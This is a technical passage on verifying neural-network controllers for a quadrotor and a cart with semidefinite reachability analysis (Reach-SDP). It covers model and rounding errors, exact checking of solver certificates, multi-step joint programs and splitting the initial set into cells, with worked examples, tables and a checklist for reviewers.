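The quadrotor's equations are nonlinear in pitch and roll but linear in their tangents, so Hu and colleagues treat tan θ and tan φ as the inputs. This substitution is exact, but it only works if the network outputs tangents.

The preprint doesn't settle this. It states that the MPC used the original nonlinear equations, whose inputs are angles, and that the network learned from the MPC's outputs. In the published version, Hu and colleagues add that the flight software should apply the arctangent to the network's first two outputs. This clarifies the intended reading and makes the arctangent part of the certified controller.

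The limits have to change along with the inputs. A pitch limit of π/9 ≈ 0.349 becomes tan(π/9) ≈ 0.364 on the tangent. If the network outputs angles and the analysis treats them as tangents, the model's horizontal acceleration at full tilt is too small by 0.015 × 9.81 ≈ 0.15 m/s². Over one second this shifts the position by about 7 centimetres, in a goal box 40 centimetres wide in that direction. Clipping the tangent at 0.349 when the real device allows 0.364 can cause an error of the same size.

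The equations are also approximate. They come from a benchmark in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019), where pitch and roll are always ±0.1 radians and thrust is either 7.81 or 11.81 m/s². A different network chooses among the eight combinations, and the task is to keep the quadrotor within 0.32 metres of a planned path for at least ten seconds. Hu and colleagues reused the equations but allowed tilts more than three times as large and any thrust from zero to 2g.

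The model's approximations matter more over this wider range. Tilting the quadrotor by θ accelerates it sideways by τ tan θ, where τ is the vertical part of the thrust per kilogram. The model uses g tan θ, which is correct only when τ = g. The manoeuvre requires a descent of about 0.4 metres within a second. A constant τ of 0.8 m/s² below g could produce this descent, and would make the real sideways acceleration about 8 percent smaller than the model's. The model also lets pitch jump from one limit to the other between two steps, while a real quadrotor needs time to rotate.

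### Between the samples and after the last one

Hu and colleagues discretized the quadrotor's equations with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. This would introduce an error for most plants, but here the acceleration is constant during each step, so the position is a quadratic function of time, which the method reproduces exactly. The quadrotor's matrices, like the cart's, therefore add no discretization error.

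The specification can still fail between two samples. In the published cart example, the cart can be at 5 metres after one second and at 5 metres after two, but halfway between it is at

5 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5² = 5.125

metres, outside the permitted region. The certificate doesn't cover this excursion.

When acceleration a is constant during a step of length δ, as it is for these plants, the position stays within |a|δ²/8 of the straight line between its two sampled values. Tightening the position limits by this amount accounts for the motion between samples. This margin is 12.5 centimetres for the cart, but only about 4 millimetres sideways and 12 millimetres vertically for the quadrotor, whose steps are much shorter. Velocities need no correction because they change linearly within a step.

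For other linear plants, the engineer can reuse the one-step program to bound the state partway through a step, using the matrices A, B and c for the shorter time. These bounds apply only at the chosen times, so the times between them still need a separate margin.

The certificate also covers only the steps up to N. In the preprint's cart example, if the cart is at the corner (0.25, 0.25) of the goal box, its next position is 0.5 + u/2 and its next velocity is 0.25 + u. The position stays in the box only if u ≤ −0.5, and the velocity only if u ≥ −0.5, so the cart stays in the goal only if u = −0.5. A trained network is unlikely to produce exactly that input. Proving that the cart stays near the origin after step N requires a positively invariant set.

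Neither experiment includes disturbances. A steady wind that accelerates the quadrotor at 0.1 m/s² moves it 5 centimetres in a second if the controller doesn't react, which is as long as the semi-axis of the initial ellipsoid. Adding wind through the disturbance term w would enlarge the reachable sets, and they might no longer satisfy the specification.

### From a numerical solution to a proof

Even for a perfect model, the solver's output isn't yet a proof, because rounding can leave the matrix M of the one-step theorem with a tiny positive eigenvalue. If all eigenvalues of M were strictly negative, the solver could lower the bound a little further, so at the best bound M always has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which rounding can make slightly positive or negative. *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) describes the same difficulty in a geometry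 problem, where the solver's matrices usually lie close to the edge of the permitted region.

Deeper networks can make the numerical difficulties much worse. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) studied a relaxation of networks alone, in the form that searches for the worst mixture. Solvers work reliably when some feasible mixture has a matrix whose eigenvalues are all clearly positive. For networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits, the smallest eigenvalue could be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers, a solver using 512-bit arithmetic completed only 18 percent of the problems. Reach-SDP uses somewhat different constraints, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but its clipping adds two layers to every controller.

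Solutions still need to be checked even when the solver is formally verified. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) presents what appears to be the first such solver, with almost 18,000 lines of machine-checked proof written by the AI model Claude. The proof treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, and it guarantees only that the returned solution satisfies the constraints approximately. For a safety certificate, checking each solution separately is more useful than verifying the solver, since the check doesn't depend on how the solver found the solution.

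*Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists such a check among three remedies for numerical error. The others are a solver with validated precision and one with infinite precision, which can handle only small problems. For one facet of Reach-SDP, the check can work as follows:

1. Solve the program and note the optimal offset b\*.
2. Fix the offset slightly above b\* and solve again, this time only for feasible multipliers. *Three-point bounds for sphere packing* (2022) uses this second solve because it leads the solver away from the edge, so that every eigenvalue that can be strictly on the right side is.
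3. Fix the multipliers. Round them to short decimals, and set any with a forbidden sign to zero.
4. Recompute M from these multipliers, the network's weights and the plant, using exact fractions or interval arithmetic.
5. Prove that −M has no negative eigenvalue.
6. If the proof fails, compute a guaranteed upper limit ε on the largest eigenvalue of M, and raise the offset by ε‖ξ‖²/2 as in the one-step section.
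7. Start the next time step from the corrected set.

Rounding in step 3 is harmless because the multipliers only have to satisfy sign conditions. In the sphere-packing problem, the unknowns must also satisfy linear equations exactly, which takes considerably more work.

The way to carry out step 5 that takes the least computation is Cholesky factorization, which writes a matrix as LLᵀ and fails if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Floating-point rounding could let it succeed on such a matrix anyway, so *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019) uses a safety margin that accounts for all rounding errors. The margin depends on the matrix's size and trace. For 77 rows and a trace of 1,000, it is about 10⁻¹¹, far below a typical solver's error. The kissing-number paper searches for the largest multiple of the identity that it can subtract before the factorization fails, then converts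 L to fractions and bounds the remaining error with interval arithmetic.

An exact test is also possible. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) checks that all principal minors are nonnegative, where a principal minor is the determinant of the matrix left after deleting some rows and the matching columns. A matrix with 20 rows has more than a million principal minors. But if all its eigenvalues are strictly positive, the 20 minors in the upper left corner are enough to prove that, which is another reason to do the second solve.

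The one-neuron loop shows the procedure on a small scale. Its best provable lower end is −7/8, where M has two eigenvalues of zero. Raising the offset from 0.875 to 0.9 and changing the neuron's multiplier λ from 0.5 to 0.49 gives

```
−M/2 = [  0.125  −0.245   0.25  ]
       [ −0.245   0.49   −0.5   ]
       [  0.25   −0.5     0.525 ]
```

The three leading principal minors are 0.125, 0.001225 and 0.000018125. All are positive, which proves that x⁺ ≥ −0.9, and a pocket calculator is enough to check this. In practice the offset needs to rise by much less than 0.025.

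Step 6 gives a valid bound for any multipliers with the permitted signs, although poor multipliers may make the bound too loose to be useful. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) built a solver around a similar correction in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. The solver needs lower and upper limits on every neuron's value, and it can stop after any iteration with a valid bound.

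For an ellipsoid, the correction enlarges the set instead of moving a facet. The engineer holds L and m fixed and recomputes M and its limit ε. The real loop then satisfies ‖Lx⁺ + m‖² ≤ 1 + ε‖ξ‖², so multiplying all semi-axes by √(1 + ε‖ξ‖²) restores the guarantee. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and ‖ξ‖² ≤ 1,000, the semi-axes grow by 0.005 percent.

### A checklist for reviewers

- Check the specification with simple arithmetic before looking at any sets. Can the plant cover the required distance within the speed and input limits?
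- Obtain the exact weights of the deployed network, and run the encoding test against the code that will control the device, including any rescaling, arctangent and clipping.
- Compare the units and limits of every input in the model with those of the actuator.
- Confirm that the initial set contains every state in which someone might switch the controller on.
- Ask for the bounds on linearization error, disturbances and computing delay, and check that they hold over all the computed sets.
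- Find the smallest gap between a computed bound and its limit. It has to exceed the correction for motion between samples, and the bound should already include the padding against solver error.
- Recheck the multipliers with a separate program that shares no code with the solver. Each step must start from the corrected set of the step before.
- Simulate the original differential equations from the corners of the initial set. If a sampled state lies outside its computed set, the encoding or the model is wrong.
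- Ask what the controller does after step N, and who has proved that it is safe.

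## Bound several steps at once

The recursion encloses the reachable states in a polytope or ellipsoid after every step, and each enclosure can add states that no trajectory visits. Putting the constraints of k consecutive steps into a single semidefinite program and enclosing only the final states can reduce this excess. Chen and colleagues call this "one-shot" analysis. *OVERT* (2021), which presents a verification algorithm for nonlinear plants, calls it "symbolic" and calls methods that compute an explicit set after every step "concrete". The version of Reach-SDP that Hu and colleagues published is concrete, so the joint program below is an extension.

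### One program for k steps

The joint program needs one copy of the network's variables per step. Let h(j) hold the outputs of all hidden neurons at step j, and z₁(j) and z₂(j) those of the clipping layers. The long vector becomes

Ξ = (x(0), h(0), z₁(0), z₂(0), …, h(k−1), z₁(k−1), z₂(k−1), 1)

The later states need no entries of their own, because the plant equation expresses them through the others. With d = B u_max + c, the first two are

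x(1) = A x(0) − B z₂(0) + d

x(2) = A² x(0) − AB z₂(0) − B z₂(1) + (A + I) d

In general, x(j) = X_j Ξ. The matrix X₀ selects x(0) from Ξ, and X_{j+1} = A X_j + D_j, where D_j has −B in the columns of z₂(j), d in the last column and zeros elsewhere. If the plant changes over time, each step uses its own A, B and c.

The three change-of-basis matrices keep their roles:

- E_in picks out x(0) and the 1, so the initial set enters the program only once.
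- E_mid produces the inputs and outputs of all ReLUs at all k steps. The first hidden layer at step j receives W₀X_jΞ + b₀, which ties each copy of the network to the ones before it. The other layers are the same as in the one-step program.
- E_out produces x(k) and the 1, so its upper rows are X_k.

The condition also looks the same as before:

E_inᵀ P E_in + E_midᵀ Q E_mid + E_outᵀ S E_out ⪯ 0

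If Ξ holds the values from k steps of the real loop, the same argument as in the one-step proof shows that x(k) lies in the candidate set.

The joint program needs to bound only the directions that the specification constrains. In the preprint's cart example, these are the four sides of the permitted box or goal box at each of the six steps, so 24 joint programs replace the recursion's 48, though the joint programs are larger.

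### How fast it grows

The matrix has n_x + k(n_n + 2n_u) + 1 rows, so its row count grows linearly with k. The number of multipliers grows as k² if every ReLU is paired with every other, including those at other steps. The table gives the number of multipliers for the ReLUs in two examples, a cart whose network has two layers of 5 neurons and the quadrotor, whose network has two layers of 32.

| Program | Rows | Multipliers, all pairs | Multipliers, pairs within a step only |
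|---|---|---|---|
| cart, 1 step | 15 | 102 | 102 |
| cart, 5 steps | 63 | 1,950 | 510 |
| quadrotor, 1 step | 77 | 2,625 | 2,625 |
| quadrotor, 10 steps | 707 | 246,750 | 26,250 |

With all pairs, one iteration of a dense solver takes about 7,000 times as much work for the cart's five-step program as for the one-step program. Without pairs across steps, the factor is 125, but the bounds may be looser. Successive time steps are successive layers of one deep network, and pairs across layers tend to be the useful ones. Keeping cross-step pairs only between neighbouring steps is a reasonable compromise. The quadrotor's ten-step program with all pairs is too large for a dense solver and would need methods that exploit sparsity.

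### What disappears and what remains

Bounding several steps at once eliminates the excess caused by enclosing intermediate sets in a shape that doesn't fit them. In the example of the square rotating by 45 degrees per step, the joint program for two steps contains x(2) = A²x(0), a rotation by 90 degrees. It returns the exact box, with half-width 1, whereas the recursion gives 2. Joint programs for more steps are also exact.

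The joint program also preserves dependence between steps. In the earlier example x(t+1) = −x(t) + w, with a constant but unknown w and x(0) = 0, all steps share one entry for w in Ξ. Then x(2) = −w + w = 0, and the solver returns exactly 0, whereas the recursion returned [−2, 2]. If w can change at every step, as wind can, each step needs its own entry.

The last set still needs an enclosure, so facets matter there. The relaxation gap also remains and can grow, because the program now relaxes a much deeper network. The cart's controller has two hidden layers and two clipping layers, so five steps make 20 layers of ReLUs. The added depth can also worsen the solver's numerical difficulties.

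### When the joint program is looser than the recursion

The joint program can give looser bounds than the recursion, even though it discards nothing between steps. For the one-neuron loop x(t+1) = 3x(t)/4 − ReLU(x(t)) with initial set [−1, 3], the true set at step 2 is [−18/32, 0]. The recursion with facets returns [−21/32, 0], and the joint program returns [−27/32, 0].

Write x₀, x₁ and x₂ for the states at steps 0, 1 and 2, and y₀ and y₁ for the neuron's first two outputs. The certificate for the lower end is

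27/32 + x₂ = (3/32)(x₀ + 1)(3 − x₀) + (1/4)y₀(x₀ − y₀) + (2/3)y₁(x₁ − y₁) + (2/3)(y₁ − 3x₀/8 + y₀/2 − 3/4)² + (1/12)(y₀ − 3/2)²

A mixture again proves that no choice of multipliers does better:

| Quantity | First point (weight 5/8) | Second point (weight 3/8) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 3 | −1 | 3/2 |
| y₀ | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| x₁ = 3x₀/4 − y₀ | 3/4 | −9/4 | −3/8 |
| y₁ | 9/8 | −3/8 | 9/16 |
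| x₂ = 3x₁/4 − y₁ | −9/16 | −21/16 | −27/32 |

The averages satisfy every constraint in the program, including the pair constraint between the two neurons. But the first point has x₁ = 3/4, and the real loop never has a positive state at step 1. The average of x₁ lies inside [−7/8, 0], the interval from the one-step program, so that bound does not exclude the mixture. The recursion excludes it because it describes the interval by the product (x₁ + 7/8)(−x₁) ≥ 0, which is negative at both points.

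Certificates can be chained only if the first step proves the kind of inequality that the second step uses, as it does when the set between them is an ellipsoid. The first certificate shows that 1 − ‖Lx(1) + m‖² is at least a weighted sum of the original constraints, and the second uses a multiple of the same quantity. Substituting the first into the second gives a certificate for the joint program with the same bound. The joint program is therefore never looser than a recursion through ellipsoids, provided both use the same constraints on the neurons. In the example, the ellipsoid program returned [−7/4, 5/4] for step 1, and a recursion from that interval can't prove a better lower bound than x₂ ≥ −21/16.

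When a polytope bounds the state between two steps, the first step gives one linear inequality for each facet, and the second step uses products of pairs of these inequalities. These products are generally not weighted sums of the original constraints, so the polytope adds information as well as discarding some. Bounding the steps one at a time can therefore give tighter or looser bounds than bounding them together.

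Linear relaxations don't have this problem, because both steps use linear inequalities. Chen and colleagues proved that when the facet directions are fixed, one-shot bounds are at least as tight as step-by-step ones for methods they call separable. The constraints in these methods couple neurons in different layers only through the network's own connections. Separable methods include linear programming, mixed-integer programming and CROWN, which bounds a network's output above and below by affine functions of its input. The theorem doesn't cover Reach-SDP, whose pair constraints couple neurons across layers.

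Chen and colleagues also found that when they propagated affine bounds forward from the input of their oscillator network, the one-shot boxes were looser than the step-by-step ones after only two steps. The one-shot boxes were tighter when they propagated the bounds backward from the output, as CROWN does.

### Keep the intermediate sets as constraints

A simple solution to the problem with polytopes is to run the recursion first, then add the constraints of its intermediate sets to the joint program. Since x(j) = X_jΞ, the quadratic constraint for R̄(j) takes the same form as the one for the initial set, with its own multipliers. With one product per pair of opposite facets, an octagon adds four multipliers per step.

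The enlarged program is never looser than the recursion's last step. It contains all of that step's constraints, so the solver can reproduce that step's certificate by setting the other multipliers to zero. The software can also use the intermediate sets to find and remove the neurons that never switch at each step.

In the one-neuron loop, the set [−7/8, 0] shows that the neuron is off at step 1. Removing this second copy of the neuron improves the joint bound from −27/32 to −21/32, which only matches the recursion. Adding (x₁ + 7/8)(−x₁) ≥ 0 improves it further, to about −0.624:

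| Method | Lower end at step 2 |
|---|---|
| true set | −0.5625 |
| joint program with the step 1 set kept | −0.624 |
| recursion with facets | −0.656 |
| joint program alone | −0.844 |
| recursion with an ellipsoid at step 1 | −1.31 or lower |

The combination gives a tighter bound than either part alone because the product also restricts mixtures over the starting states. The mixture that gives the old bound of −7/8 combines points with x₁ = −1/2 and x₁ = −3/2, and the product averages −15/64 over these two points.

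*OVERT* uses one-step sets in a similar way. Its algorithm replaces each nonlinear function in the plant with piecewise linear bounds, which hold only over a known range of states. It finds these ranges with quick one-step computations, then links all the steps in a joint query.

### Evidence from other methods

The published experiments that bound several steps at once use linear bounds or mixed-integer programming, not semidefinite programming. They show how much excess comes from intermediate enclosures, but not how Reach-SDP's relaxation gap would change over many steps.

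The clearest comparison is Chen and colleagues' test on a cart balancing a pole. They trained a network with two layers of 100 neurons to reproduce the whole closed loop in steps of 0.05 seconds, then computed boxes by linear programming. The one-shot boxes stayed informative for 30 steps, while the recursive ones did so for fewer than eight. Computing the first eight steps took 161.3 seconds with the one-shot method and 3.1 seconds with the recursion. In a test using CROWN-style bounds and a different model of the same system with disturbances, one-shot analysis was again tighter, but both approaches became too conservative after three steps.

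Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU exactly, so the network adds no relaxation gap, no matter how many steps a query links. In *OVERT*, the task was to prove that a pendulum's angle stays above a limit for 25 steps. With a controller of two 50-neuron layers, computing the reachable sets one step at a time took less than four minutes, but the sets were too loose to prove it. Adding joint queries ending at steps 10, 20 and 25 proved it in just under twelve minutes.

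*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) extended joint queries to harder problems. It verified a car model over 50 steps with five joint queries of ten steps each. Its simpler bounds on the plant reduced the time from 16,348 seconds with OVERT's algorithm to 3,941, but the final set was about 60 percent larger. On an aircraft model with six state variables, OVERT's algorithm took more than three hours for a joint query of three steps, while the new algorithm stayed under three hours even for 20 steps. But at 20 steps, the new algorithm's sets were several orders of magnitude larger than those from OVERT's tighter bounds. Errors from loose bounds on the plant still accumulate when all the steps share one program.

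The longest horizon comes from Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. Generative planners, such as diffusion models, are far too large to verify, so Nath and colleagues fixed a planned path and verified a small network that steers the robot along it. For a wheeled robot and a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons, computing CROWN-type bounds over 100 steps took 101 seconds. A quadcopter with 12 state variables took 2,153 seconds, with the initial set split into four. The network needed to be small, because when they analysed a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons directly, the bounds diverged although the simulated trajectories didn't.

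### Choosing where to take joint steps

Chen and colleagues recommend linking as many steps as time and memory allow. For a long horizon, this means dividing the steps into blocks and computing an enclosure only at the end of each block. *OVERT* uses block lengths chosen by hand.

Sidrane and Tumova automated the choice. Their algorithm takes a time budget and has two phases:

1. In the search phase, every query starts from the initial set. The first covers one step, the next two, and so on. After each query, the algorithm estimates the time per step from the slowest query so far and multiplies it by the full horizon. It continues searching while the result fits within the remaining budget.
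2. In the jump phase, it covers the remaining steps in blocks no longer than the longest search query. It makes the blocks roughly equal, because a short block at the end could leave the final set loose.

On a car problem with ten steps, bounding one step at a time took 10 seconds and produced sets with 37.7 times the volume of boxes around simulated states. Hand-chosen blocks of steps reduced the ratio to 4.90 in 400 seconds, and blocks chosen by the algorithm reduced it to 3.89 in 117 seconds. Across four problems, the algorithm matched the accuracy of hand-chosen blocks in 20 to 70 percent less time. A larger time budget doesn't guarantee tighter sets, and the algorithm can exceed its budget because it assumes that computation time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

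That assumption would be badly wrong for Reach-SDP. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the work per iteration by about 64 if all pairs are included, or by about 8 if pairs across steps are left out. The number of unknowns is a better predictor of the time, and the software can count them before it starts.

Reach-SDP can also use a sliding window of k steps, which combines short blocks with the intermediate sets:

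```
R̄(0) = X₀
for t = 1, …, N:
    s = max(0, t − k)
    build the joint program from R̄(s) to step t
    remove the neurons that never switch over R̄(s), …, R̄(t−1)
    add the constraints of R̄(s+1), …, R̄(t−1)
    for each direction aᵢ: minimize bᵢ, then pad it against solver error
    R̄(t) = all x with aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ for every i
```

Each program spans at most k steps, and its bound is at least as tight as the bound from a one-step program starting at R̄(t−1). The padding ε‖Ξ‖²/2 is somewhat larger than before because Ξ has more entries.

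A window of two or three steps is a sensible start. If the excess comes mainly from the shape of the sets, a longer window should keep reducing it. If it comes from the relaxation gap, as in the one-neuron loop, extra steps add a lot of computation for little gain, and splitting the initial set is more promising.

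## Split the initial set

The second remedy is to split the initial set into cells, bound the reachable states from each cell with the same semidefinite programs, and combine the results. Starting from a smaller set narrows the relaxation gap, which linking several time steps leaves in place.

### A uniform grid

The simplest version, which Everett and colleagues give for Reach-SDP and similar methods, uses a regular grid:

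```
cut X₀ into cells C₁, …, C_m
for each cell Cᵢ:
    run the recursion from Cᵢ to get R̄ᵢ(1), …, R̄ᵢ(N)
for t = 1, …, N:
    R̄(t) = R̄₁(t) ∪ … ∪ R̄_m(t)
```

The union contains every reachable state, because each trajectory starts in some cell Cᵢ and its state at step t lies in R̄ᵢ(t) by the proof for the recursion. The only new requirement is that the cells cover X₀. They may overlap, but a gap between them would leave some starting states without a guarantee. Neighbouring cells should use the same stored number for their common boundary, because rounding could otherwise open a gap.

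If the initial set is an ellipsoid, the engineer can divide a box around it into cells and discard the cells that don't overlap the ellipsoid. Each remaining cell gets constraints for both its own box and the ellipsoid, since every starting state in the cell satisfies both. Using the boxes alone would include many states outside the ellipsoid. In six dimensions, the smallest box around a ball has about 12 times the ball's volume.

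### Why smaller cells give tighter bounds

Suppose a neuron's input ranges over [−w, w]. An equal mixture of the inputs −w and w has an average input of 0 and an average output of w/2, but a ReLU outputs 0 at 0. The relaxation allows such mixtures, so its error at this point is w/2. Using a smaller cell that halves the range also halves the error. If the range no longer includes zero, the neuron never switches and the error disappears.

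*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) similarly splits the range of control inputs, because its linear bounds on a network get looser as that range widens.

For the one-neuron loop x⁺ = 3x/4 − ReLU(x), a single cut is enough. The facet programs returned [−7/8, 0] for the initial set [−1, 3], while the true next set is [−3/4, 0]. Cutting at the midpoint gives the cells [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. In the second cell the neuron stays on, and the bound is exactly [−3/4, −1/4]. In the first cell the neuron still switches, but the bound is exact there too. With y = ReLU(x), the certificate for its lower end is

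3/4 + x⁺ = (3/8)(x + 1)(1 − x) + y(x − y) + (y − (x + 1)/2)² + (1/8)(x + 1)²

The upper end is 0 as before, so the union is [−3/4, 0], the true set.

The cut tightens the bound because it makes the constraint on the starting state stricter. The mixture that limited the old bound combined x = 2 and x = −2. The new cell's product, (x + 1)(1 − x), is −3 at both points, so no choice of weights makes the mixture satisfy the new constraint.

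The cut doesn't have to be at the crease, but its position matters:

| Cut at | Lower end of the union |
|---|---|
| no cut | −0.875 |
| −0.5 | −0.775 |
| anywhere from 0 to 2 | −0.75 (exact) |
| 2.5 | −0.792 |

The midpoint cut also tightens the bounds at later steps. Neither cell's set at step 1 contains a positive state, so the neuron is off from then on and every later bound is exact. The lower bound at step 2 is −0.5625, compared with −0.624 from the best joint program in the last section.

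### The cost

Cutting each of n state variables into r pieces produces rⁿ cells, and each needs a full run over all time steps:

| Pieces per variable | 2 variables | 6 variables | 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

For the preprint's cart example, 16 cells require 16 × 48 = 768 semidefinite programs. For the quadrotor, splitting each variable's range in half requires 640 programs, and splitting it into four requires 40,960. The cells are independent, so a computer with 16 cores can process 16 of them at once. Each cell's programs may also be smaller than the originals because more neurons never switch between active and inactive within the cell.

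In Everett and colleagues' test on a double integrator, 16 cells cut Reach-SDP's error from 207 to 12 for about 16 times the runtime.

### Test the cells separately

The software can check each cell's set separately without constructing the union, because the union lies inside the goal exactly when every cell's set does, and avoids an obstacle exactly when every cell's set does. If some cells fail, the specification still holds for all starting states in the cells that passed. Nath and colleagues similarly define a certified region of attraction as the starting states whose computed sets stay in the safe region and end in the goal.

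If the goal and the permitted region are convex, enclosing the union in its convex hull doesn't change the verdict, because a convex region that contains all the pieces also contains their hull. Enclosing the union in a polytope doesn't change it either if the facet directions include the normals of the goal and the permitted region. But if trajectories from one cell pass an obstacle on the left and those from another pass it on the right, the hull can cover the obstacle even though each cell's set avoids it. An enclosure also makes the analysis worse when the next time step starts from it, as the section on later steps shows.

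### Refine the worst cell first

A uniform grid cuts everywhere, although much of the excess may come from a few cells near a crease. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, developed a greedy scheme for networks alone that decides where to cut by comparing the bounds with simulations. The version for feedback loops, from Everett and colleagues' later paper, works as follows:

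1. Simulate trajectories from random starting states and record the smallest box around the simulated states at each time step.
2. Bound the reachable sets from the whole of X₀, and put X₀ on a list together with its sets.
3. Take from the list the cell whose set extends furthest outside the simulated box. One option is to compare the sets at the last time step.
4. If all of this cell's sets lie inside the simulated boxes, mark it as finished.
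5. Otherwise cut it in half, bound the reachable sets from both halves, and put both on the list.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the list is empty or the budget of time or runs is used up. Return the union of the sets from all finished and remaining cells.

The simulations affect only the order of the cuts. The cells always cover X₀, so the result is valid whenever the procedure stops, even if the samples miss important states.

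The greedy choice suits the aim of a tight outer box, since splitting a cell that doesn't touch the edge of the current bound can't move that edge. The distance in step 3 can be adapted to other aims. For a reach-avoid specification, for example, it should count only the directions the specification constrains.

Step 4 can keep cutting a cell whose bound is already exact, because the bound must include any extreme state reachable from the cell, and random samples almost never hit such a state exactly. In the one-neuron loop, the bound for the cell [−1, 1] is exact and includes −3/4, which only the starting states −1 and 3 can reach. The simulated range will stop just short of −3/4, so the procedure will keep cutting the cell. It needs a small tolerance or a fixed limit on the number of cuts.

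In the 2020 experiments, Everett, Habibi and How combined the greedy rule with CROWN and compared the combination with an older simulation-guided method, which refines the newest cell on the list and bounds the network with interval arithmetic. On a random network with two inputs and 50 hidden neurons, the greedy scheme used 280 cells in two seconds. The area of its output set exceeded the true area by 1.8 percent, an error 95 percent lower than the older method's.

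A variant first picks an input whose output lies in the middle of the samples, and grows one large cell around it for as long as the cell's output set stays inside the simulated box. That cell does not need to be split. The variant ended with 275 cells and the same error, so the extra step made little difference on this network.

The greedy rule isn't always better than the older one. With CROWN and 100 runs each on a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the older rule reduced the error of the output box from 3.29 to 0.012, while the greedy rule reduced it to 0.053. On a much deeper network, the greedy rule did better, with an error of 0.12 against 0.20. Semidefinite programming without cuts had an error of 1.90 on the shallower network, so for this network with two inputs, many runs of a loose method gave a smaller error than one run of a tight method.

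### Cut again at later steps

Cells that are small at the start can grow. If the loop stretches distances by 20 percent per step, a cell is 2.5 times as wide after five steps, and neurons that never switched in it may start to do so. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, therefore cut the set again at every time step:

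1. Enclose the current union in the smallest axis-aligned box.
2. Cut this box into a uniform grid of cells, and bound the network's output over each one.
3. Optionally cut each cell into subcells, which reuse the cell's network bounds.
4. Move every subcell forward by one step, take the union, and return to the first step.

The number of cells stays constant because the method discards the old cells each time. Jafarpour and colleagues used 16 cells at each control step of 0.25 seconds in a test on a nonlinear vehicle model with four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

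Enclosing the cells' sets in one box at each step can undo everything gained by splitting. For the square that rotates by 45 degrees per step, even the exact union of these sets needs a box √2 times as wide as the previous one, so the half-width after ten steps is 32, the same as without cells. If the engineer instead cuts the square once into r × r cells and never merges them, the half-width is 1 + 31/r, or 8.75 for 16 cells.

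In one dimension, enclosing the reachable set in a box adds no unreachable states, because a continuous loop maps an interval to an interval. In higher dimensions, splitting again is worthwhile when the true reachable sets fill most of their boxes and most of the excess comes from relaxing the neurons.

### Cut where the cells grow

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, avoid the merging by cutting a cell only when it is about to become too wide. The user sets a maximum width ε for each state variable. For every cell and control step, the algorithm does the following:

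1. Move the cell forward through a fraction γ of the control step, and compute the ratio C of its new width to its old width.
2. Estimate the width at the end of the step as C^(1/γ) times the old width.
3. If the estimate exceeds ε, return to the start of the step, cut the cell in half along every state variable, and repeat the procedure for each of the 2ⁿ pieces.
4. Otherwise, move the cell forward to the end of the step.

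For γ = 0.1 and C = 1.05, the estimated width is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the old width. A discrete-time system has no states between steps, so the algorithm would use γ = 1 and measure the next set directly.

The algorithm limits how many times in succession it may cut a cell and how deep in the resulting hierarchy it computes new network bounds. Cells below that depth reuse the bounds from the larger cell they came from. With two state variables and limits of 6 and 2, there can be 4,096 cells but only 16 network analyses per step.

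Harapanahalli and colleagues justify the approach with a bound on the error. For a loop in continuous time, the computed box at time t extends from any true trajectory by at most

e^(ct) w₀ + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c)(ℓ_u η + ℓ_w ω)

Here w₀ measures the cell's initial width, η the error of the network bounds and ω the size of the disturbance. The constants ℓ_u and ℓ_w describe how strongly the plant responds to its control input and to disturbances. The contraction rate c is negative if the boxes shrink and positive if they grow. Cutting cells reduces w₀, and analysing the network on smaller cells reduces η. Smaller cells can also have a lower c, but cutting does not reduce ω.

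On the vehicle model, with at most two successive cuts, Harapanahalli and colleagues compared their algorithm with a uniform grid. Times are averages over 100 runs, and the volume is that of a box around the final set:

| Deepest network analysis | Method | Time | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cut | uniform grid | 1.85 s | 1.99 |
| 1 cut | adaptive, ε = 0.2 | 1.58 s | 1.69 |
| 1 cut | adaptive, ε = 0.25 | 1.24 s | 1.85 |
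| 2 cuts | uniform grid | 4.27 s | 0.80 |
| 2 cuts | adaptive, ε = 0.2 | 3.33 s | 0.79 |
| 2 cuts | adaptive, ε = 0.25 | 2.64 s | 0.99 |

Adaptive cutting took 14 to 38 percent less time. But analysing the network on smaller cells affected the volume much more than the choice between adaptive and uniform cuts did.

They also compared several methods on the double integrator over five steps, each with a small and a large budget:

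| Method | Small budget: time, final area | Large budget: time, final area |
|---|---|---|
| contraction-guided cuts | 0.08 s, 0.10 | 0.83 s, 0.0075 |
| same interval method, uniform grid | 0.26 s, 0.15 | 1.47 s, 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP, uniform grid | 0.21 s, 0.15 | 3.15 s, 0.010 |
| Reach-LP, greedy cuts | 0.91 s, 0.53 | 2.16 s, 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.96 s, 0.54 | 3.68 s, 0.012 |

The contraction-guided method was the fastest and the most accurate at both budgets. Greedy cuts did worse than a plain grid here, probably because the greedy rule tightens the outer box while this test measured the area of the union. The greedy rule doesn't refine a cell whose set is loose but lies inside the simulated box, even though that set adds to the area.

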